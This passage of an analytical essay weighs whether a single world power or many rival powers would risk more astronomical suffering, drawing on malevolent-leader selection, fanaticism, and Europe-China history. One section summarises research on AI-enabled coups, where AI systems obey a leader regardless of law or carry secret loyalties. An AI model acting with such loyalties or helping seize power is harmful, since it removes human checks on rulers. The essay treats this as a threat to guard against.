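Compromise could make astronomical suffering more likely. A cruel faction with 1% of the world's power would have a 1% chance of winning everything in an all-out struggle. Under a deal that divided resources in proportion to power, it would certainly get 1% of them. If suffering is proportional to the resources a cruel faction controls, the expected amount is the same in both cases. But if 1% of the resources is enough to cause astronomical suffering, the deal raises the chance of it from 1% to nearly 100%. A good compromise would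 therefore have to restrict what each faction does with its share, perhaps by giving the cruel faction something else it wants.

### Bargains between the stars

Tomasik also considers how compromise might work after civilisation has spread through space. He imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across. Digital copies of the most distant representatives would take 55 million years to arrive, and decisions would take as long to travel back. He estimates that the congress could still complete about 10,000 rounds of negotiation before the expansion of space pulled the region apart.

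Checking that every power complied with an agreement would be harder than negotiating it. A power in a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors, and the others might be too far away to prevent it. A singleton would have much the same difficulty with a distant colony, so this objection counts against both arrangements.

Tomasik thinks the easiest time to reach a compromise is before anyone leaves Earth. The factions could each take a different part of the universe, or they could agree on a mixture of values and send it everywhere. The mixture seems much better for potential victims, because people who objected to a faction's cruelty would be nearby and might have enough power to stop it. Dividing the universe would give a cruel faction whole galaxies to itself. Either plan would require the settlers' goals to stay stable for billions of years, which Tomasik considers very difficult.

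### Restraint between anarchy and hierarchy

The political scientist Daniel Deudney rejects the choice between anarchy among rivals and an unrestrained ruler. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he proposes the term "negarchy" for an order in which the members restrain one another. His example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. It lacked the monopoly on legitimate violence that defines a state, yet its members had too little autonomy to count as a system of independent states.

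Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that security requires avoiding two extremes, anarchy, which exposes people to attack from outside, and hierarchy, which exposes them to despotism at home. He adds that technology has enlarged the area within which people must avoid both. A mountain range might once have restrained two hostile peoples, but it would do little against nuclear missiles, so institutions now have to provide more of the restraint.

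Deudney only partly agrees with those who oppose a singleton, because he concludes that the world needs a government, as long as its parts can restrain one another. In a review of *Bounding Power* (2008), the political scientist Takashi Inoguchi objects that the book doesn't explain how to reach such a government without a great deal of violence or a rigid hierarchy, which the government is meant to prevent. Deudney's main example also ended in a civil war after 74 years. That is short compared with the futures considered here, though perhaps long enough to build a better arrangement.

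*Liberalism Forever* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) defends liberal institutions for the far future, rather than any particular outcome, because institutions that nobody fully controls keep discovering improvements nobody could have planned. In the nineteenth century, for example, no one could have imagined that a coal miner's counterpart in the next century might be an ultrasound technician. If this is right, several free societies could correct mistakes that would persist under a single plan.

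### Victims without a seat

Liberal institutions and mutual restraint have worked much better for people who could take part in them than for those who could not. The American Union's system of vetoes protected minorities, including slaveholders, but enslaved people had no vote. Liberal democracies later allowed the spread of factory farming, which, according to Forethought's 2025 essay, did not exist in 1900.

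The essay also argues that past moral progress may be a poor guide to the future. Many mistreated groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, but chickens cannot do any of these things. Digital minds might be able to protest, but their designers could build them so that they never complain.

This is a serious weakness in the argument for compromise. In the worked example, the payment depended only on what the sympathisers owned and how much they cared. If there had been a thousand times as many victims and the sympathisers hadn't noticed, they would have offered the same amount. An agreement could give the victims guardians with their own money and votes, but the powers that profit from the suffering would have to consent. A singleton could protect the victims without that consent, but it would still need a reason to care about them.

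Sympathisers can sometimes win a partial victory. Tomasik imagines a robotics company that trains its machines with a painful but very effective method. After a long political fight, the company is allowed to use the method only when it can convince an ethics committee that it needs to. Far fewer robots suffer, even though they took no part in the negotiations. How much suffering remains depends on how strict the committee is.

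### A partly verbal dispute

Some people who want a singleton may want the same thing as some who want coordination. Bostrom counts a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton, so a treaty that enforced itself equally well would presumably count too, though a narrow treaty that members could leave would not.

Assadi also finds the line between world government and strong coordination blurred. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence in its territory. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or several by this definition. A similar confederation that covered the whole world would be just as hard to classify.

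Assadi's bound is the same whether or not strong coordination counts as a form of world government. The chance of having neither is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% either way, and multiplying by the 70% chance that there is no strong defensive advantage gives 21%.

There is still disagreement about whether the member powers should keep enough territory, wealth and weapons to resist the rest or leave. If each of ten powers had an independent 1% chance per century of abandoning a ban on torturing digital minds, the chance that at least one would do so within a thousand years would be about 63%. The ban would be more secure if no power could leave, but if the other members later voted to permit torture, a power that objected could not withdraw and shelter the victims.

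## Who would come to rule a singleton

How much good an inescapable ban does depends on who enforces it. In most kinds of singleton, a person or small group either rules or chooses the goals of the machine that rules, usually after beating rivals. If the competition for sole power favours ruthless people, a singleton will probably have a worse ruler than someone picked at random. Critics of a singleton tend to think the competition does favour ruthless people. Defenders can reply that there are several ways of gaining sole power, and that some are much safer than others.

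### Malevolent people and power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue in detail that rulers' personalities are a reason for concern. They call a person malevolent if he or she has very high levels of at least some of the four Dark Tetrad traits. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own gain. Narcissists overestimate their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous and reckless and feel no guilt, and sadists enjoy causing pain. Everyone falls somewhere on each scale. Many people flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's small embarrassments, but very few would kill old friends to stay in power.

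Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and made their loved ones watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler told his men to hang the people who had plotted to kill him in 1944 with piano wire and to film their deaths. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler had the film shown again and again. All three dictators spent enormous resources on their personality cults.

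Althaus and Baumann suggest two reasons why malevolent people often gain power. Narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to come with an obsession with power or fame, so malevolent people try harder to gain power. They may also be better at gaining it, especially in an unstable country without the rule of law, where anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a considerable disadvantage. The cleverest also know how to hide their malevolence. Churchill, for example, said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

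In the worst case they describe, a Hitler or Stalin has AI that does what he wants and the technology to upload his mind, so he could rule forever with nobody left to restrain his sadism. They consider this a significant s-risk.

This argument depends on Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism tending to occur together. Machiavellianism and narcissism are the traits that most plausibly help people win power, but sadism is the one most likely to make a secure ruler torment people for its own sake. A narcissist with no rivals might be content with worship. Althaus and Baumann report that the three traits are correlated, and that psychologists have proposed a general "dark factor" behind them, comparable to general intelligence. Even so, many ambitious, manipulative people may take no pleasure in others' pain.

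### Weak points in the evidence

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that little of this is established. Their historical evidence is a correlation between malevolent leaders and great harm, and even that may be partly due to hindsight. Historians look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused disasters, and may overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Most research on psychopaths uses prisoners, who were impulsive enough to get caught, so it may be a poor guide to the patient, self-controlled people who would be most dangerous in high office.

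Other causes could also explain the atrocities. Political instability helps malevolent people rise and makes mass killing more likely whoever is in charge. Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideology may have mattered more than any leader's character, but they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm.

Power may also corrupt people who were decent when they won it. Screening out cruel candidates wouldn't prevent this, but term limits might.

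Harsh systems do not always produce harsh rulers. Althaus and Baumann mention Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos I of Spain as people who held power in fairly autocratic regimes and used it comparatively well. A handful of examples on each side cannot show how strongly such systems favor harsh people, but even a fairly weak bias might matter if people have to win several contests to reach the top.

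### How selection adds up

Suppose 1% of the people who compete for power are malevolent, and each of them is five times as likely to win as any other contender. In a contest with many entrants, the chance of a malevolent winner is

(0.01 × 5) ÷ (0.01 × 5 + 0.99) ≈ 4.8%.

If the winners of many such contests then compete with one another, 4.8% of the new contenders are malevolent, and the same advantage applies again. After three successive contests, the chance of a malevolent winner is about 56%. This result depends heavily on the size of the advantage.

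| Malevolent contender's chance, relative to others | After one contest | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely to win | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Equally likely | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Twice as likely | 2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Five times as likely | 4.8% | 20% | 56% |
| Ten times as likely | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |

Nobody has measured the advantage, and the 1% is a guess too. The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays the same at every stage, but someone who betrays allies to win a party leadership may find that nobody trusts them in the next contest. It also assumes that each contest has many contenders. If each has only two, a malevolent contender with the same five-to-one edge beats an ordinary opponent five times in six, and three contests raise the malevolent share from 1% to only about 4.5%.

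The same arithmetic applies to leaders in a multipolar world, who also won contests to get where they are. A singleton adds at most one more contest, though that contest may be impossible to rerun.

### Leaders who died in office

None of this would matter much if rulers were only figureheads for larger social forces, as Tolstoy believed. Comparing countries before and after a change of leader is a poor test of his view, because a failing economy can itself bring a leader down. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. It excludes assassinations because their timing might. From records of more than 1,100 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, it identifies 57 suitable deaths and compares economic growth in the five years before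 and after each.

The variance of changes in growth was 31% higher around these deaths than at other times. It should have been no higher if leaders made no difference. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so a five-year average would have a variance of about 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2. An extra 31% is about 2.2, and its square root is 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, if successive leaders are unrelated in quality. The average change in growth after a death was close to zero, because some successors did better and others did worse.

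The effect came from autocrats, for whom the estimate rose to 2.1 points. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Even among autocrats, Jones and Olken found no effect where political parties existed, and much stronger effects where there was no legislature. Leaders who had seized power may have mattered more than other autocrats, but that result was less conclusive.

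Economic growth is a very different outcome from cruelty. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, though wars are rare enough that their sample might have missed a change. The study supports the narrower claim that an unconstrained ruler's personal qualities can change the course of a whole country. It also gives some reason to think that a party or a legislature can limit this effect, even in countries that nobody would call democracies.

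### Fanatics

A ruler could also cause astronomical suffering out of a sense of justice. After *Reducing long-term risks*, which was about personality, Althaus co-wrote *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which is about belief. The later essay defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain that they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence. Unlike merely malevolent people, many fanatics will sacrifice themselves for the cause. A sincere and personally generous fanatic could easily pass a screening test for dark traits.

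In practice, the leaders of fanatical movements have nearly always had dark traits as well, and their followers have often been ordinary people looking for certainty. The essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. Its authors, who say they aren't historians, made the classifications behind these figures. The figures exclude accidental famines and all killing of animals.

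A sociologist commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that people who think of themselves as reasonable can do terrible things too. Western governments encouraged the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. Althaus replied that fanatical anti-communism largely drove that support, and that the governments were violating their own principles. Another commenter thought this came close to excluding such cases by definition, since Marxists similarly say that Stalin violated theirs. That criticism seems right about the labels, but it doesn't make a fanatical world ruler any less dangerous.

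The most direct evidence about astronomical suffering comes from a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Some respondents agreed that, if there were no hell, people ought to make one where the wicked would suffer terribly without end, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, and 19–25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

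One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people. If a ruler tormented that many for a million years, they would suffer 80 trillion years of agony in total, more than all the years humans have lived so far. Ticking a box in a survey is easy, and many of these respondents might recoil from actually inflicting such suffering, but in a singleton one ruler willing to inflict it would be enough.

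### Conquest, treaty or coup

How much any of this counts against a singleton depends on how it forms. Imagine ten great powers whose leaders have each won two contests of the kind in the table, so that about 20% of them are malevolent. If one power then conquers the rest, and malevolent leaders keep their five-to-one advantage, the chance that the winner is malevolent is about 50%. (This is slightly less than the 56% above because ten is a small field.)

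Conquest may require different qualities from a struggle inside one country, though. It takes science, wealth and allies, and fanatics have trouble with all three. The Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics" and drove many of their best scientists into enemy countries. Fanatical movements also often see one another as mortal enemies, which makes alliances hard to keep. If malevolent leaders were only half as likely as the others to win the last contest, the 50% would fall to about 11%. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also notes that such regimes can make exceptions to their dogma in the fields that matter for power, or steal what they can't invent, and the Soviet Union did build nuclear weapons.

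Some conquerors may want only to rule. In an exchange under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one participant argued that "pure conquerors" are less dangerous than fanatics because they have no reason to want anybody to suffer forever and would be open to compromise. A critic who thought the essay blamed ideology too readily cited the religiously tolerant early Mongol Empire. Conquest by such a ruler could still be brutal, but the victor would have no wish to keep the defeated in pain once they had submitted.

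If the same ten leaders instead set up a world government by treaty, with decisions made by majority vote, malevolent leaders would control the outcome only if there were at least six of them. The chance of that is less than 1%, compared with 50% for conquest. This assumes that each leader has an equal vote and that the malevolent ones can't bribe, frighten or fool the others. A treaty is also harder to get if every power must agree, because a dictator could demand immunity at home, or a share in running the new government, in return for joining.

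The remaining route is for a small group to take power using advanced AI. In the past, anyone who seized a country needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) warn that AI could do the work of these people, so their cooperation would no longer be needed. Their main concerns are AI systems that obey a particular leader regardless of the law, systems with secret loyalties built into them, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

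Later work also takes the danger seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, while acknowledging great uncertainty about the problem's scope and possible solutions. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* discusses Glasswing, a project in which the AI company Anthropic strengthened critical organisations' defences before deploying a model with much better hacking abilities. The post considers this a useful precedent, but notes that it also let a few private actors decide who could protect themselves.

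This route may not favour the ruthless as strongly as war or revolution does. The people in a position to try would mostly have risen through companies and governments, where murder doesn't help people advance. But each would decide whether to try, and malevolent people might be more likely to. Suppose 100 people could attempt a coup, and one of them is malevolent and has a 50% chance of trying, while each of the others has a 2% chance. On average there would be about two and a half attempts, and the malevolent person would make about 20% of them. If AI made a coup easy and bloodless, the others might be more tempted. If each of them had a 10% chance of trying, the malevolent share of attempts would fall to about 5%, but there would be about four times as many attempts.

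Whether any group could get far enough ahead of the rest to form a singleton is disputed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 74% probability to transformative AI being multipolar. Sotala and Gloor think superintelligence is the most likely route to a singleton, which suggests that if one does form, it probably won't be by treaty. That is unfortunate, because a treaty is by far the safest of the three routes.

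### Keeping the worst people out

Althaus and Baumann would like psychologists to develop tests for malevolence that clever people can't cheat. Questionnaires don't meet this standard, since anyone can lie on them. Interviews with former colleagues and spouses are harder to cheat, and governments already use them for top-secret clearances. Brain scans might eventually be harder still, although judging people by their brains instead of their behaviour raises ethical problems. 80,000 Hours suggests making "non-malevolence" a condition of political office or of influence over powerful new technology.

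Even an imperfect test for malevolence could help. If a test caught 80% of malevolent candidates and wrongly rejected 10% of the rest, using it once would cut the chance of a malevolent winner after three contests from 56% to about 22%. Using it before every contest would cut the chance to 1.4%, provided its errors were independent each time. If the same skilled deceivers passed it every time, the chance would stay at about 22%.

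The same test would be dangerous as a basis for accusations. When only 1% of candidates are malevolent, more than nine in ten of those it rejected would be innocent. That may be tolerable for a job with plenty of applicants, but Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could also use such results to brand its opponents as psychopaths. A singleton's ruler would be well placed to do this because there would be no foreign experts to contradict the findings.

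A simpler method would be to choose leaders by lottery, as some ancient cities did for many offices. Malevolent people would then be, on average, as common among leaders as in the population. Althaus and Baumann observe that this could be better than a fierce competition that rewards the most ruthless, but worse than a good selection procedure. Giving one randomly chosen ruler permanent power would still be very risky, so a large assembly chosen by lot makes more sense.

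Other safeguards suit particular kinds of singleton. If the first uploaded minds are likely to become powerful, choosing carefully whose brains to scan is crucial. To prevent coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several independent bodies share access to the strongest systems. These measures seem more practical than personality tests, because they also work against fanatics and ordinary opportunists, and don't require judging anyone's character.

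The best reply to the whole selection argument is that people could found a singleton by consent. States that feared a tyrant would refuse to join until the constitution made one unlikely, and they could insist on elections, screening and a strong legislature. Althaus and Baumann themselves think that democracies plausibly select for more trustworthy and benevolent leaders. But democracies don't do so reliably. After Hitler's first coup attempt failed, he came to power through a democratic system, helped by established politicians who thought they could control him. Some voters also like ruthless leaders, at least when they expect other people to be the victims.

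Consent at the founding also does little to screen later rulers, and the presidency of the world would be more sought after than any office in history. If 50 successive presidents each had a 1% chance of being malevolent, the chance of at least one malevolent president would be about 40%. Screening at the founding would then matter less than whether that president could cancel the next election.

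## What history shows about unity, division and cruelty

A world president who cancelled an election would rule people with no foreign country to flee to. Nobody has lived under such a ruler, but many people have lived under empires that covered most of the world they knew, and others have lived among dozens of rival kingdoms. If unity makes rulers crueller, or division helps people correct moral errors sooner, the histories of these empires and kingdoms should contain some evidence of it.

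Historians most often compare Europe with China. Two thousand years ago, each end of Eurasia had an empire of more than fifty million people, and both empires later collapsed. China reunited in the sixth century, but Europe never did. The historian Walter Scheidel estimates in *Escape from Rome* that Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's people and that no later power ruled more than about 20%. He also finds, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Escape from Rome* (2019), that East Asia had a single dominant power in 68% of the years between 220 BCE and 1875, while Europe had a balance among several powers for 98% of the period he measured there.

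### Why Europe stayed divided

The comparison would be misleading if Europe had stayed divided because its people already valued freedom unusually highly. That attitude, rather than division, might then explain any kindness in later European history. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tested whether geography alone could explain why Europe stayed divided.

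They divided the world's land into hexagons with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk, and treated each one as an independent state in 1000 BCE. The more productive a hexagon's land, the more often it fights its neighbours. In a war between states i and j, state i wins and takes the disputed hexagon with probability

Y_i ÷ [(Y_i + Y_j) × (1 + d)],

where Y is the total productivity of a state's land and d measures how much terrain and climate hinder conquest. On easy ground, where d is 0, a state three times as productive as its neighbour wins 75% of the time. In rough country with d = 2, it wins only 25% of the time, the neighbour wins 8%, and the other two-thirds of wars end without conquest. Border areas can also break away.

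The team ran 30 simulations, each covering 2,500 years. They measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region and adding the results, so a region under one state scores 1 and a region split equally among five scores 0.2. By 1500, China scored close to 1 and Europe about 0.2. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the team removed both the obstacles to conquest and the differences in land productivity.

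Geography could therefore have kept Europe divided regardless of what its people believed. That makes the comparison more useful, though mountains and farmland affect many things other than the number of states.

Scheidel approaches the same question by asking how different history would have had to be for Europe to get another empire like Rome's. He examines seven occasions, from the East Roman reconquests of the sixth century to Napoleon, and concludes that a small change would not have produced a lasting empire on any of them. This is some evidence that a multipolar world can last for a very long time, but it has no bearing on whether such a world is less cruel.

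### Refuge for dissenters

The best historical argument for division is that it gave people with unpopular ideas somewhere to go. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) argues in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* that Europe's rulers failed to coordinate, not that they were especially tolerant. To suppress an idea throughout Europe, they would all have had to agree on which ideas to suppress, and even the Catholic powers couldn't. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV fell out with the Habsburgs, the main Catholic dynasty, and denounced the leader of the Catholic revival in England as a heretic.

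Thomas Hobbes and Hugo Grotius both escaped hostile governments by going to Paris, while the Frenchman René Descartes spent many years in the Netherlands. After the Sorbonne condemned a book by the philosopher Helvétius in 1758, he went to England and then to Potsdam, and by 1765 he was back in favour in France. Voltaire bought an estate near the Swiss border so that he could flee France quickly, but he chose the French side because Geneva restricted private theatres.

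Books could escape censorship even when their authors didn't. According to VoxEU, smugglers took Galileo's banned works out of Italy, and Protestant printers published them in Strasbourg and Leiden. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors.

Chinese scholars had fewer such options. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, Koyama (2021) notes that the state often persecuted intellectuals through "literary inquisitions", particularly under the Qing dynasty, which ruled from the seventeenth century until 1912.

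Refuge also depended on how much Europeans had in common. Scholars in different countries read and answered one another, so an idea that survived in Amsterdam could still influence Paris. Mokyr thinks isolated states would have lost this benefit and a single empire would have had too little competition, so the best arrangement was in between. Settlements around distant stars might be much more like isolated states.

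Division did not guarantee free thought either. *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017) quotes a passage from a later book by Mokyr suggesting that fairly minor changes to history could have left Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas. Scheidel thinks no minor change would have given Europe another empire. Both could be right, because a church or an alliance of like-minded rulers can suppress dissent across many states.

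The people who benefited most from division were those whom other rulers wanted. Princes competed for famous scholars, who gave them advice and prestige. *The Interjurisdictional Migration of European Authors of Liberty* describes a similar mechanism, in which rulers had to act with restraint because dissenters could leave. Slaves and farm animals had no competing princes to appeal to. They could gain only indirectly, if a writer who cared about them found refuge and persuaded others.

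Refuge protected bad moral ideas as well as good ones. Descartes taught that animals are machines, and Grotius held that a free man could lawfully sell himself into slavery. The history supports the claim that division makes ideas harder to suppress, but it is much weaker evidence that division reduces cruelty. If someone thought it 50% likely that division speeds up moral progress, and judged this history to be one and a half times as likely if that is true as if it is false, they would raise their estimate to 60%, and a much larger increase would be hard to justify.

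### The price of division

Mokyr grants that the wars among Europe's states sometimes did enough damage to wipe out the benefits of competition. France fought religious wars from 1562 to 1598, and the Thirty Years' War devastated Germany from 1618 to 1648.

Koyama, citing a study he wrote with Chiu Yu Ko and Tuan-Hwee Sng, reports that war was more common in Europe than in China, but that the most devastating wars before modern times took place in China. Apart from the Black Death and the Thirty Years' War, post-Roman Europe suffered fewer region-wide disasters. He also cites research that compares China to a wheel with a single hub, which is efficient but less able to withstand shocks than Europe's looser network.

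Counting wars therefore doesn't show which region suffered more. If a divided region has a war every 20 years that kills 1% of its people, and a united one has a war every 300 years that kills 15%, both lose an average of 0.05% a year. The united region has longer periods of peace but far worse catastrophes. Some of China's wars were also fights over who ruled the empire, such as the seventeenth-century struggle in which the Qing replaced the Ming. A singleton could still face wars of that kind unless nobody could overthrow it.

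Division also forced states to keep more soldiers relative to their populations. Koyama calculates that Qing China had about 0.5% of its roughly 150 million people under arms in 1700. England and France each had about 2% in 1695, during a war, and Sweden had 8.5% in 1707. The Roman Republic had 5.3% of its people in the army in 225 BCE, when it still had serious rivals. By 100 CE, when Rome controlled the whole Mediterranean, the figure was 0.6%. But Rome had been at war in 291 of the 310 years up to 101 BCE, so its subjects went through three centuries of conquest before this relative peace.

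Competition among European states also harmed people on other continents. Scheidel argues that rivalry gave these states strong reasons to send ships and soldiers overseas. China's Ming dynasty had launched great voyages in the early fifteenth century, but mostly for prestige, and it stopped them when opinion at court changed. No single court could have called off Europe's expansion. If Scheidel is right, the division that protected Europe's philosophers also contributed to colonial conquest and the Atlantic slave trade. He writes that economic growth, useful knowledge and the ability to dominate others were "closely and inextricably intertwined".

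This evidence should count for a singleton at least as much as the stories of exile count against one, because the slave trade alone harmed millions of people. But it doesn't show that united empires treated outsiders well. Rome enslaved many of the people it conquered, and the Qing expanded far to the west.

### Large states and violent death

In *The Evolution of War* (2012), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris makes the broadest historical case for large political units, which he later developed in the book *War! What Is It Good For?* Among hunter-gatherers, he argues, a group that lost a fight could usually move away. Farmers who lost had fields and houses to leave behind and neighbours on every side, so the winners often absorbed them into a larger society. The new rulers then suppressed fighting among their subjects, partly because a peaceful population paid more taxes and made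 a stronger army. Over thousands of years, this made people safer and richer, although the conquests themselves involved rape, slaughter and enslavement.

Morris gives these figures for the share of people who died violently:

| Society | Share who died violently | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stone Age societies | 10–20% | Anthropologists' estimates |
| Roman, Han and Mauryan empires | 2–5% | Morris's guess |
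| Eurasia's main farming regions, 200–1400 CE | 5–10% | Morris's guess |
| The world in the twentieth century | 1–2% | Modern records |

The rise in violence after 200 CE matters most here. Great empires broke up, and so did the new ones that replaced them. Morris thinks everyday violence grew as governments weakened, even though wars between states became smaller. If he is right, forming a large state that later collapses may do more harm than never forming one. For example, if 3% of people in a region died violently during 300 years of unity and 12% did during the following 100 years of chaos, the rate would average 5.25%, slightly worse than in a divided region with a steady rate of 5%.

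Morris admits that no reliable statistics survive for the ancient empires, so the two middle rows rest on his reading of literature, art and scattered excavations. *On the Spoils of War*, in Stanford Magazine, describes the long decline in violence as one of the best-documented parts of his book, but others dispute the explanation. *Blood and Leviathan*, a review in Reason, argues that Morris leaves out scarcity, which limited people's choices until innovation accelerated in the seventeenth century.

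Another objection is that a state may look peaceful only because it is large. The psychologist Steven Pinker calculated that war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year in 27 recent societies without states, and at most about half as many in states. The anthropologist Dean Falk, who studied the question with Charles Hildebolt, replies in Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* that small societies are not more violent, and that "there is safety in numbers". *War, what is it good for?*, a post by one of the researchers on a related project, describes data from 295 societies and 430 conflicts going back to 2500 BCE. In larger populations, a smaller share of people took part in conflict. A village of 100 people might send 25 to fight, but a country of 100 million could hardly feed and arm 25 million soldiers.

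If population size explains most of the decline, uniting the world would add little, since many countries are already very large. Even on Morris's account, the lowest rate comes from a century with dozens of independent states and two world wars. His evidence supports having governments strong enough to keep the peace at home, which a multipolar world can also have. It is strong evidence that states are safer than anarchy, but only weak evidence that one state would be safer than many.

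Morris gives a separate reason to worry about continued division. He argues that war used to create larger and safer societies, but since the mid-twentieth century another great war could destroy the world instead of uniting it. He asks whether the long growth of political units will level off with a single world government or end in collapse. He also sees signs that institutions are developing faster than weapons.

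Rates of violent death also leave out most forms of cruelty. A slave who worked in a mine until old age doesn't appear in the table. Morris writes that by virtually any measure, including cruelty to animals, the world is less violent than it was for our grandparents. That may be true of people beating their dogs or horses, but factory farming spread during the same decades.

### Killing by governments

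The political scientist R. J. Rummel drew almost the opposite lesson from the twentieth century. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in combat. He called this killing "democide", a term that covers genocide, massacres, deadly forced labour and deliberate famine. Totalitarian governments did most of it, and democracies did far less. He concluded that "power kills", and that governments with absolute power kill the most.

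Rummel's death totals are controversial. He collected published estimates for each episode, set a low and a high figure, and chose a value in between. This tends to exaggerate the total when some sources are wildly inaccurate, because an estimate can be far too high but cannot fall below zero. If 20,000 people died and the published figures run from 10,000 to 200,000, the midpoint is 105,000, more than five times the actual number. In 2004, the historian Tomislav Dulić argued that Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia were much too high and relied on poor sources. Rummel replied that errors about one country could not overturn a pattern found across many.

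The total also depends on what counts as murder. Rummel at first left out most deaths in China's Great Leap Forward, because he thought the famine was unintended. In 2005 he changed his mind and added about 38 million deaths. Together with a much higher estimate for colonial rule, this raised his total for the century to about 262 million.

Even if his original figure were twice the true one, governments would still have murdered more than twice as many people as died in combat. A singleton with an unrestrained ruler could therefore end war but leave the larger danger, murder by governments, in place. But war and mass murder are hard to separate. The Nazis killed most of their victims in countries they had invaded, so preventing the invasions would have saved many of them.

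Rummel's evidence is about power within a state, whereas a singleton concentrates power over the whole world. All the governments he studied had foreign rivals, and this did not stop the worst of them. His argument counts more strongly against a world dictatorship than against a world republic. It gives strong reason to worry about any ruler without internal checks, whether the world has one state or many. It gives much less reason to prefer many states to one if the internal checks are equally good.

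### Empires with neighbours

No past empire was a singleton. The Roman and Han empires coexisted and knew of each other, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues mention a Roman delegation that reached China in 166. Both empires also faced raiders from the Eurasian steppe. Koyama and his co-authors argue that this threat helped to unite China, since a severe danger from one direction encourages people to pool their armies, while weaker threats from several directions favour separate states.

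So even China's emperors had to prepare for an outside enemy and had some reason to keep their subjects productive and loyal. A singleton would have neither an enemy nor that reason for restraint. It would also have less need to tax and conscript people. We can't tell from past empires which of these differences would matter more.

Ancient emperors also lacked modern means of control and had to rely on messengers and distant officials. According to Morris, an army strong enough to guard the frontier was often strong enough to overthrow the ruler, and no ancient or medieval ruler solved this problem for long. A singleton with reliable surveillance and machine soldiers might not have this problem, so the collapse of every ancient empire is poor evidence that a singleton would collapse. Likewise, emperors may have ruled remote provinces mildly more because they lacked control than because they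 were kind.

Historians have very few cases to compare. Even if unity had no effect on cruelty, the more united of two regions would have a 50% chance of being the crueller one. Six independent pairs in which the more united region was always crueller would be much better evidence, since the chance of that happening by luck is only 1 in 64. But historians don't have six such pairs. Koyama observes that most research compares Europe with China, and that the Middle East and India need closer study. He adds that even for Europe and China, nobody yet knows how much political division mattered.

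The regions weren't independent either. Mongol armies attacked both ends of Eurasia, inventions spread from one end to the other, and by the nineteenth century European powers were fighting wars in China. Two hundred years of later history may therefore be one connected case.

Most of the research is also about the causes of prosperity, not kindness. A society can invent steam engines without caring more about suffering, and may use them to cause more of it. A better test would compare how soon united and divided regions began to protect slaves, prisoners and animals. That would be difficult, because scholars and officials wrote most of the surviving sources, and slaves left few accounts of their lives.

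## Which world has less expected suffering

History provides too little evidence to settle the comparison, so any estimate has to combine guesses about cruel rulers, outside checks, war, competition and how long mistakes would last. A simple model with illustrative numbers can at least show which guesses matter most.

### One cruel ruler or a few

A world of 100 equal, independent powers, each with a 5% chance of turning cruel, has the same expected suffering as a world where a singleton governs the same population and has the same 5% chance. In both worlds, an average of 5% of the population is under cruel rule. But the chance that at least one of the 100 powers turns cruel is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

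A hundredth of an astronomical population can still be astronomical. If one star supported 10^25 minds, a hundredth of them would be 10^23, about a trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived. So in this example, anyone who wants to minimise the chance of astronomical suffering anywhere should strongly prefer the singleton. The preference reverses if only larger disasters count.

| Share of the population under cruel rule | Chance with 100 powers | Chance with a singleton |
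|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 99.4% | 5% |
| At least 5% | 56% | 5% |
| At least 10% | 2.8% | 5% |
| At least 50% | Practically zero | 5% |

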